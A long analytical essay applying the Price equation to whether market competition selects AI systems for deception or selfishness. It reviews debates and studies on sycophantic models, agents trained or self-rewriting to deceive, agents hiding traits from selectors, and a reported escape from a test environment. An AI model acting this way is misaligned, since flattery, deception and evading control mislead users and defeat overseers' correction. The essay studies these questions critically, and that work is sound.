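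| 3. Some kinds spread faster | A definition of fitness | Which kinds, and by how much |
| 4. Selfish agents spread faster | A name for this, a positive covariance | Whether it is true |
| 5. Human choices do not offset this | Terms in which to record those choices | What buyers, developers and regulators do |

Evidence for the first three premises is easy to find. Companies adapt AI models to different uses, developers reuse designs and data even when they train a model from scratch, and some products sell better than others. Hendrycks's critics mostly accept these premises. The dispute is about the fourth and fifth, to which the equation contributes only vocabulary.

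The equation requires no similarity between one version and the next, so Hendrycks is also wrong to write that it "only requires similarity." The equation would still hold if companies retrained every successor to behave the same way, whatever its predecessor did. Similarity matters because selection cannot accumulate without it.

A little similarity is not enough to make selection important. If heritability were 0.05 instead of 0.85, selection would lower the shopping assistants' mean disclosure by 0.5 percentage points in a quarter instead of 8.5. Retraining that raised disclosure by an average of one percentage point would more than offset this.

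In an appendix to the paper, Hendrycks gives stricter conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that are sufficient for a particular trait to evolve by natural selection. The trait must vary. It must also covary with how much information individuals leave behind, and the covariance must be "partly due to the causal role" of the trait. The variation must be retained "without developmental bias", so that successors do not all drift in one direction for other reasons.

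These conditions are a clear improvement. The looser ones could hold merely because fast AI agents were replacing slow ones, with no effect on honesty. The stricter ones apply to honesty itself and require a cause, which the Price equation cannot provide. They are also harder to meet, because a company can deliberately introduce a developmental bias by training each new model to be more honest than the last. Selection might still outweigh this bias, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but they would no longer guarantee that outcome.

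Hendrycks does offer historical evidence that competition erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect. The deep learning systems that came after it were more capable and versatile, but much harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up a safety property for performance. In Sober's terms, though, it looks like selection for performance and only selection of opacity, meaning that opacity spread because it came with performance. Nothing in this history suggests that a transparent system that performed as well would lose.

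### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases the spread of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no bad intentions. If "selfish" means only "tending to spread", the fourth premise is true by definition, because fitness measures how much something spreads. The charge of tautology then applies to the argument itself, whether or not it applies to the Price equation.

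A cocker spaniel is selfish in this sense. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, discussing animal domestication, the central analogy of *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that describing the dog's genes as manipulating breeders with floppy ears adds nothing to the fact that people like floppy ears. A world full of AI agents that are selfish in this way might be pleasant.

The alarming conclusion depends on the ordinary meaning of "selfish", in which selfish agents deceive people or seek power. Hendrycks notes that selfishness in his technical sense doesn't entail power-seeking or even self-preservation, since both can reduce an agent's fitness. The claim that deceptive or power-seeking agents spread faster therefore requires evidence.

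His argument from extra options is the main support for this, and it works only if cheating usually goes unnoticed. Suppose an assistant that conceals defects leaves 1.2 successors if customers never find out and 0.2 if they do, while one that discloses defects leaves 0.8. If d is the chance that customers find out, the concealing assistant's average fitness is 1.2 − d, so concealment spreads only while d is below 0.4. The option to cheat can also be a handicap from the start, because a customer may pay more for an agent known to lack it.

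The appendix contains some evidence that meeting the three conditions need not lead to bad results. It lists ten kinds of thing that evolve and explains how each meets the conditions. Scientific theories do better if they are accurate, car designs if they are reliable, and legal systems if they are fair and efficient. Hendrycks replies that most of these are not agents and many cannot exist without people. That difference may well be important, but it is a fact about AI agents and doesn't follow from the conditions.

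### A question of degree

Hendrycks believes the Lewontin conditions move AI risk out of "the realm of speculation" and make it "a question of degree". He argues that evolution is assured and only the intensity of evolutionary pressure is uncertain. The pressure will be high if AI agents adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if companies and countries compete hard.

However, the intensity of selection does not determine its direction. The variance of relative fitness among the assistants, which measures how much selection of any kind is taking place, was 0.04 in the first quarter. If the disclosing assistants had left 1.2 successors each and the concealing ones 0.8, the variance would have been the same, but the selection term would have been +0.10 instead of −0.10. Faster adaptation would speed up whichever change was under way.

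A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. AI agents have many traits, and developers watch only some of them, so it would be surprising if competition favoured none of the bad traits. Some erosion is therefore likely, but predicting whether honesty in particular will fall requires evidence about honesty.

Saying how evolvable AI systems are also requires a way to measure it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators have no reproducible way to tell when a group of AI systems has become evolvable enough to need controls. They suggest adding such a test to existing methods of managing AI risk.

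### Breeding by buyers

The Lewontin conditions can hold whether or not anyone directs the selection. They hold for wolves that hunt in a forest and for dogs whose owners choose which ones breed. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using this to switch between two meanings of natural selection. He first shows that AI agents undergo it in the broad sense, which includes breeding, and then infers that they will turn out selfish because wild animals do. But wild animals are the product of blind selection, which nobody directs.

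Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones. AI developers similarly decide which systems to release and which to drop, and they have reasons to drop those that deceive or disobey. Boudry and Friederich call systems selected this way domesticated but do not equate domestication with safety. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army could select its AI weapons for how well they kill.

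They extend the argument to markets. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures exposed by the bombing helped bankrupt the airline.

Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding. He considers the line between artificial and natural selection unhelpful, because competition determines most of what buyers and developers choose. A company that insists on safer but less profitable agents may lose to one that doesn't, so its preferences make little difference. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that an agent that understands how people select it can hide the traits they dislike, and that people may come to depend on an agent too much to replace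 it.

The reply shows that buyers are under pressure, as Pan Am was, but not what the pressure favours. But passengers hear about crashes, whereas a customer whose AI assistant conceals a product's defect may never connect the faulty purchase with the assistant. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and is so opaque, but they see no reason why this should favour selfishness. One possible reason is that people choosing AI systems, like breeders, can select only on what they can see.

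They also call the argument about hidden traits circular, since an agent must already be selfish to hide its selfishness. They seem to overlook that imperfect training could produce the first such agent, much as mutation produces new traits in biology, and selection could then spread it. But they are right that selfishness could increase gradually over many generations only if developers also kept missing it.

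The Price equation doesn't support either side here. It treats selection by a breeder and predation by a wolf alike, because both affect how many successors an individual leaves. This generality lets Hendrycks apply the equation to AI, but it also prevents him from using it to infer what AI will become.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Two biologists and an AI researcher reopened the dispute in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. But *Evolvable AI* treats the comparison with domestic animals as too reassuring, judging by the passages Boudry quotes and answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

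One of their objections is that AI has many selectors. A company may favour docile systems, but the platforms and users who adapt them later may favour systems that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders produced the dogs and crops of the Middle Ages, and that varied preferences make one selfish type less likely to take over. He says that if someone breeds AI for a harmful purpose, the harm comes from that person's intentions and not from blind evolution.

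This defends the distinction between breeding and blind selection well, but values can erode under either. Suppose that developers favour disclosing assistants by 1.5 to 1, and that online shops then favour concealing ones by 2 to 1. Over both stages, concealing assistants leave four successors for every three left by disclosing ones. Disclosure declines even though humans make every selection, and an analyst who studied only the developers would expect it to rise.

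A second objection is that people breed cows for milk, which doesn't affect whether people can control them, but will breed AI for intelligence, which does. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill at one task doesn't bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about agents that can plan, write software and deal with people.

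The exchange continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants the point about behaviour but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But those breeders had accidents, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

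All of them agree that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues add that imperfect attempts to stop it would favour the systems best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, and doubts that such selection will happen soon. A reader of his later post objected that OpenAI models had recently escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that developers can lose control of what agents do. AI would become feral in Boudry's sense only if people also lost control of which agents get copied.

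### Arguments that do without the equation

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a worry about competition that doesn't assume selfish agents spread. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute, companies and states have an incentive to rely on it, and those that refuse fall behind. People gradually lose influence, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

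This argument depends on the claim that competition rewards replacing people, which economists can investigate directly. It doesn't require AI systems to differ in their values, or any value to decline from one generation of systems to the next. The Price equation could be used to track the share of decisions that companies leave to AI, but that wouldn't strengthen the argument.

Competition might also produce good values. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a talk in December 2025 that human kindness and fairness evolved under harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight each other. He also expects competition to preserve variety. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single type has replaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others adapt to exploit or resist it, which is a form of frequency dependence.

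Millidge doesn't claim that this will happen everywhere. He lists conditions under which cooperative values evolve:

- Many agents have roughly equal power.
- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
- Agents can cheat, so that norms against cheating are useful.
- Agents remember one another and have reputations.
- They can communicate well.
- They cannot calculate the best moment to betray a partner, and so rely on general rules such as not stealing.

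He then asks whether AI agents will meet them, and finds reasons for doubt. Some agents may be far more powerful than others. Agents may be able to merge, or to read each other's minds so well that cheating becomes impossible. They may also be smart enough to work out when betrayal would benefit them. His view is more useful than a general faith in competition because we can check each of these reasons.

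The main difficulty is that the cooperation might not include people. Hendrycks accepts that AI agents might cooperate with each other, but he expects them to have little reason to cooperate with people once people have nothing to offer. He observes that humans rarely cooperate with ravens. A society of honest and generous AI agents that ignored human interests would satisfy Millidge's conditions, but its values would still have eroded if the values in question are ones that humans endorse.

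### Harré's equation for firms

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the Price equation itself to companies that employ both people and AI agents. He uses the version for groups, with performance as the trait, and divides the within-group part into four covariances. Two are between people's fitness and their own performance, and between AI agents' fitness and their own performance. The other two are between people's fitness and AI agents' performance, and between AI agents' fitness and people's performance. This division is exact if each unit is a pair of one person and one AI agent, and the pair's fitness and performance are the sums of its members'.

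Harré prefers this approach to causal models such as Hamilton's because it is the most general, and writes that "no causal presumptions are needed". That is true of the equation as a description. But his simplest equation omits the transmission term. It equates the whole change in performance with the sum of selection between groups and selection within them, so it assumes that members pass on their performance unchanged. For the shopping assistants in the first quarter, such an equation would give a change of −0.10 instead of the actual −0.06. Harré also describes people and AI agents as learners, and the effects of learning would appear in the missing term.

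The equation doesn't specify what determines fitness, so it makes no prediction. Harré separately describes AI agents as subject to selection for accurate predictions and profit, which is an assumption about fitness. That assumption could support a forecast of the agents' performance, but a forecast of their honesty would also require knowing how honesty affects accuracy and profit.

### Machines that build machines

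In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes specify exactly what makes an AI system spread, though they don't use the Price equation.

In the model, each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to buy for it. The machine's software divides its output between new machines and goods for people. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, if it has enough electricity, and then uses any remaining capacity to make goods. Every copy has the same software. The efficient type makes exactly one copy, which replaces it when it wears out, and so leaves as much as possible for people. The danger is that a small error in the software will produce a type that makes slightly more than one copy.

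What happens next depends on what buyers can see.

The market can protect people if they can read the software. Machines that make too many copies may sell for nothing. A firm that owns one then cannot cover the cost of running it at full power, so it buys less electricity and the machine makes fewer copies. The efficient outcome can be stable under such prices, but not under all the prices the model allows.

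If buyers can't see any differences between machines, they treat them all alike. Any type that makes extra copies of itself then spreads, and the only stable outcome is that machines produce only more machines.

The most realistic case lies in between. Buyers see the number of copies a machine made, plus a random error of up to a in either direction. An efficient machine therefore never shows more than 1 + a, so buyers can tell that any machine that does is inefficient. Suppose they then scrap all its copies. A machine of type h still multiplies by h times its chance of going undetected. Ely and Szentes prove that for h slightly above 1, this product is greater than 1 however small a is. The efficient outcome is therefore unstable, and again the only stable one leaves people with nothing.

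The proof relies on the assumption that the largest errors are very rare. The table compares this case with one that Ely and Szentes exclude, in which all errors are equally likely. In both cases, a is 0.1.

| Copies per machine, h | Chance of being caught if large errors are rare | Growth per generation | Chance of being caught if all errors are equally likely | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
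| 1.01 | 0.5% | × 1.005 | 5% | × 0.96 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | × 0.92 | 25% | × 0.79 |

In the case with rare large errors, the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1. The chance of being caught then grows with the square of the excess, while the benefit grows only in proportion to it, so a small enough excess is always an advantage. When all errors are equally likely, both grow in proportion to the excess, but the chance of being caught grows faster, so even a tiny excess is a disadvantage. The claim that the slightest lack of transparency leads to disaster therefore depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their size.

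The result also doesn't show how fast the faulty machines would spread. At a growth factor of 1.005, they would need about 140 generations to double relative to the efficient ones. The model also excludes retraining, because people in it cannot change the software. If developers restored the original software on a random 1% of machines in each generation, the growth factor in this example would fall to about 0.995, and the faulty machines would slowly disappear.

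We can see these limits because Ely and Szentes state what fitness depends on. That also lets them make a falsifiable prediction, that erosion will begin with departures too small for buyers to notice. This prediction is a problem for the comparison with dogs. A breeder can get rid of a dog that bites, and an AI company can withdraw a model that lies blatantly, but neither fact shows that breeding would stop a slight tendency to mislead.

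### Confident forecasts of safety

If the Price equation is a tautology, it cannot show whether selfish or helpful AI will spread, so the charge does not favour the optimists, even though Hendrycks is the one who cites the equation. Boudry and Friederich quote one optimist, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicts that a system which doesn't do what people want will be "severely unfit and soon die out", while those with even a slight edge in serving people will multiply.

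Domingos's prediction has the same flaw as the fourth premise. If "serving people" means that people keep using the system, the prediction is true by definition, and cigarettes would also count as serving people. If it means acting in people's interests, the prediction may be false. For example, customers who abandon a purchase when an assistant mentions a defect select against an assistant that acts in their interests.

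In their paper, Boudry and Friederich say only that nobody has made a compelling case that market competition will make AI selfish. Boudry goes further in his first reply to Müller and colleagues, where he maintains that AI systems will not evolve selfishness unless people let them reproduce unsupervised. He cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models score better on tests of alignment, or how well they act as people intend, and takes this as a sign that domestication is working.

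Rising scores are evidence of improvement, at least in what the tests measure, but they don't show that the market favours the improvement. Selection could be working against well-behaved systems while retraining more than makes up for it, as biased copying outweighed selection in the third of Nettle's song simulations. The average score would rise in either case, but if selection is working against good behaviour, the average would start to fall once companies stopped retraining.

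## What do studies of AI systems show about each term?

To find out whether the market favours well-behaved AI systems, researchers need separate evidence on how much the systems differ in a trait, whether the trait affects their growth, and how the systems change from one version to the next. They have some evidence on each, but it mostly comes from different systems and uses different measures of success.

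### How much models differ

Outsiders can test some traits, such as how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Guessing resembles concealing a defect, since the user can't tell a guess from knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them factual questions from many fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10/40, or 25%.

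The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Month | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | Max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | Max | 50% |
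| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Max | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Max | 59% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The two Google models ran on a different setting from the rest, so some of the gap may come from the settings, though probably not all of it.

A low rate shows that a model is cautious, not that it knows a lot. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. The rate also doesn't measure how often a model has to guess. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply that it gave wrong answers to about 17%.

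Hendrycks's first premise, that agents differ, clearly holds for this trait. But the variance in the Price equation weights each model by its share of the population, while a league table counts every model once. In October, Google was offering Carbon only to selected users, as it had at the launch of Argon. If half of all users had a model with a rate of 4% and half had one with a rate of 59%, the variance would be 0.076. If only 5% had the cautious model, the variance would be 0.014, and the selection term would be less than a fifth as large for the same slope of growth on guessing.

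### What users choose

These tests only observe the models and don't measure success. Several experiments examine what users reward, and most of these study *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them whatever the merits. The experimenters intervened by giving people AI systems that behaved differently, but they measured success by ratings and choices, not by growth.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to a market because its participants chose between AIs. 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked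 it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

To turn this result into a selection term, let z be 1 for the sycophantic AI and 0 for the other two, and suppose each starts with a third of the users. If everyone then moves to the AI they prefer, the sycophantic share rises from 0.333 to 0.546, so the selection term is +0.213, which is very strong for a single step. However, real customers also respond to price and habit, and may change their minds after following bad advice.

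*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports less one-sided results from a comparison of an ordinary AI with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary AI had the highest average satisfaction (4.41 out of 5) and trust (4.26), while the objective version scored 3.76 and 3.73. People apparently preferred the ordinary AI to the objective version but didn't want more flattery than usual. A straight line fitted to such ratings would not show this pattern.

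The objective version also scored lowest for respect, so participants may have disliked its manner rather than its honesty. Testing this would require an AI that disagrees politely. The measure of success also matters, because conversations with the objective version were slightly longer than those with the most sycophantic one (an average of 3.57 exchanges versus 3.28), although the study treats these averages as similar.

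### Do buyers pay for reliability?

Companies evidently think some customers want reliable and well-behaved AI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as the best aligned in the world as well as the most intelligent. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company raised some of the model's evaluation results and continued to change others after the launch. Advertising is evidence of what a seller expects buyers to value, but it doesn't show that buyers pay more for it. If buyers rely on the seller's own figures, the market may reward claims of reliability more than actual reliability.

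Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety and has grown very quickly, is the most obvious case of stated values and commercial success going together. But its Claude Fable 5.2 also led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in November 2026, so customers may have come mainly for capability, as customers in the earlier example came for speed. Safety research may also have made the models more capable and so helped growth indirectly. One company's history isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A reputation for safety is also too broad to stand in for a particular trait, as Claude Opus 5.5's 50% hallucination rate suggests.

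A better test would compare buyers' choices between models of equal capability and price that differ in reliability. The results would probably still vary by use. A law firm that has to check every citation has more reason to pay for a model that responds "I don't know" when it lacks an answer than someone chatting for fun does.

### Training models to win

Competition can also change a model without any rival taking its customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to appeal to simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini played twenty audience members with different biographies, who each compared two messages and chose one. The simpler training method used the messages that the majority preferred, and the other also taught the model to predict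 what the audience members thought of the messages.

Success was the share of head-to-head contests that a trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means the two did equally well. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked messages for misleading or harmful content. The table gives results for the second training method.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain in win rate | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: gain in win rate | Llama: messages with the problem |
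|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | +3.0 points | 26.7% → 29.9% | +4.9 points | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | +7.5 points | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 points | 1.0% → 1.4% |

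Nine of the ten problems became more common, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. The paper's summary emphasises relative increases, such as 188.6% for disinformation in Qwen's posts, which can make small changes sound large. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

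The gains partly carried over to people. Human participants compared 925 pairs of product descriptions, and for 520 pairs (56%) they said the trained Llama's version would make them more likely to buy. The increase in deception was less robust. With a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

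The experiment shows that training for approval can increase deception, but deception can't have caused much of the gain in approval for Llama's sales pitches. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of these had won their contests, instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless the checker missed a great many false claims, most of the gain came from something else, perhaps livelier writing. In that case, a company might be able to remove the false claims and keep most of the extra sales.

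In the Price equation, the untrained model is the predecessor and the trained model is its successor. No model gained or lost market share, so the selection term is zero and the whole change belongs to the transmission term. For Llama's misrepresentation, that change (Δz) is +0.3 percentage points. An analyst who looked for the effects of competition only in the selection term would miss them, just as studies of firms miss the imitation of successful rivals.

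*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless describes training on human feedback as cultural selection on AI. This fits the Price equation's accounting if the population consists of messages, because the audience keeps one message of each pair and discards the other.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also studies change within a lineage. Agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, and GPT-4o acted as the client, who could not check the bidders' claims. Success was the share of contracts won. After one session, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. In the setting that permitted deception, the share won by an agent built on Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims.

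The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that deception wins. The agents already deceived the client in at least 84% of single-round sessions before any rewriting, and permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but did little to improve their results. Rewriting may also have improved the bids in ways other than deception. The client also could not check anything, even afterwards, which removes the main reason a real contractor has to be honest.

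### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a training reward for responses like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

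Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. It measured success by thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, and the results were favourable. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the signals from users were positive. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

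This is good evidence that users' short-term approval can push a company towards worse behaviour. It doesn't isolate how users respond to sycophancy, because the A/B test compared whole versions of the model, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company's correction matters just as much. Both the harmful change and its reversal belong to the transmission term, and an analyst who compared only the early April and mid-May models would have seen almost no change.

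In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. Users' attachment to a model can therefore help it survive. But these users were not asking for the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and they may have missed GPT-4o's warmth or familiar style more than its tendency to agree with them. The protest shows that some users felt strongly, but it doesn't show how many would have left.

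### Populations of agents under selection

In a simulation, researchers can set the market's rules and watch several generations of agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives. Each began with 1,000 units of money. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a randomly reworded copy of the system prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, so they could not plan around them.

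Every answer earned 100 units, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for each *token*, or short piece of text, they wrote. At first, the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in both markets. A third condition had no money, and in each round Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two randomly chosen agents with reworded copies of others. They ran each condition ten times.

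| Condition | Accuracy, first round → last round | Tokens per answer, first round → last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The second row is the closest thing yet to a demonstration of selection eroding values. Agents that wrote less survived longer. They also made more mistakes, because the model works out hard sums by writing down the steps. Accuracy had no effect on an agent's balance in that market, so in Sober's terms there was certainly selection for brevity and only selection of inaccuracy.

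The third row gives a rough idea of the transmission term. Accuracy rose without selection, although with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. If rewording does tend to improve the prompts, selection in the token market outweighed that improvement. Some of the improvement in the first market may also have come from rewording. Subtracting the third row from the first wouldn't show how much, because agents were replaced nearly three times as often without selection as in the market with fines.

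The first row is the best experimental evidence for the optimists, because selection made agents very accurate when the market charged them for their mistakes. The experiment shows that markets can erode accuracy when nobody pays for it and it costs something to provide, not that they erode it in general. Customers would soon notice arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, but they might not notice a slightly worse summary of a contract.

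Luck and descent also mattered. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Any harmless quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread along with the prompt's brevity. This is one reason to repeat such experiments and count each run, rather than each agent, as one observation.

Other simulations illustrate how much depends on the rules:

- In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), researchers measured the payoffs of payoff-maximising, cooperative and deceptive agents and then calculated which would spread. In one game, the payoff-maximising agents dominated. The calculation assumes that each type copies itself faithfully, so the transmission term is zero by design.
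- *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who imitate one another's choice of AI assistant and the attitude they tell it to adopt. With moderate selection and some random changes, the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix and no single type takes over.
- In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of agents' actions when they had to compete to survive, and disappeared when they competed for mates instead. But the agents' behaviour came from how the underlying model responded to its situation, so this is a direct effect of the environment and not evidence that peaceful agents had more offspring.

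In all of these studies, the researchers intervened and counted payoffs, survival or reproduction as success. That makes the causes clearer than in market data. But the researchers also chose what success would depend on, which is the main thing we don't know about real AI systems.

### How to measure it in a real market

To estimate the two terms for real AI systems, an analyst would first define a population, such as all general-purpose models that the public could use on 1 October and on 1 January. The analyst should include models that disappear between those dates and count models from new companies as entrants. Many models learn partly from the output of several earlier ones, and some products combine models from two companies, so the analyst has to choose a rule for assigning predecessors and report whether another rule changes the result.

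The analyst must then choose how to weight the models. The number of users is the natural choice if the concern is how many people an AI misleads. Revenue better reflects a company's ability to build successors, but it also changes with prices. For example, OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Token counts reflect how much work a model does, but also how wordy it is. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon used 29% fewer tokens per task than Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer who moved the same work from Opus to Carbon would seem to be using AI less.

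The trait test has to stay the same between the two dates. When Artificial Analysis updated its test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores although the models had not changed. Models should be tested at the effort setting customers use, which may not be the maximum.

Here is how the calculation would work for hallucination rates, using the published rates for two companies' models and invented market shares.

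| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users at the start (invented) | 70% | 30% |
| Share of users at the end (invented) | 60% | 40% |
| Earlier model and its rate | GPT-6 Astra, 50% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| Later model and its rate | GPT-6.2 Astra, 59% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |

The average rate rises from 36.2% to 39.8%. The selection term is −4.6 percentage points, because users moved to the company whose models guess less. The transmission term is +8.2 points, because both companies' newer models guess more than their predecessors. With these shares, customers' choices made the increase smaller. Comparing only two dates could still mislead about the trend, and quarterly measurements over several years would show it much better.

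Even a long series of such calculations would only describe what happened. To find out whether guessing affects growth, a company could randomly assign users to two versions of the same model, one trained to admit ignorance more often, and compare how many in each group still use and pay for the model months later. The versions should match in speed, knowledge and tone. If 80% of users normally stay for three months, detecting a fall to 79% would take about 25,000 users in each group, which a large AI company could easily provide. The test should last long enough for users to discover wrong answers, since short tests favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. The test would still miss customers who join because of a model's reputation.

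Measuring the transmission term requires a different experiment. A company could train the same model twice, once with rewards based on user approval and once without, and compare how often the two versions guess or flatter. It should also test changes in combination, because OpenAI found that each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own.

Outsiders can already do some of this. The hallucination rates are public, and Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the original test's questions, a tenth of the total. El and Zou released their simulated markets, and Ying and colleagues published their scenarios. The missing data are mostly about success. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, publishes token counts for each model, but its customers are not typical of all users. AI companies sometimes announce total users or revenue but rarely break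 them down by model. OpenAI described its A/B test of the GPT-4o update as positive without publishing the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much users' approval increased or whether it would have lasted.
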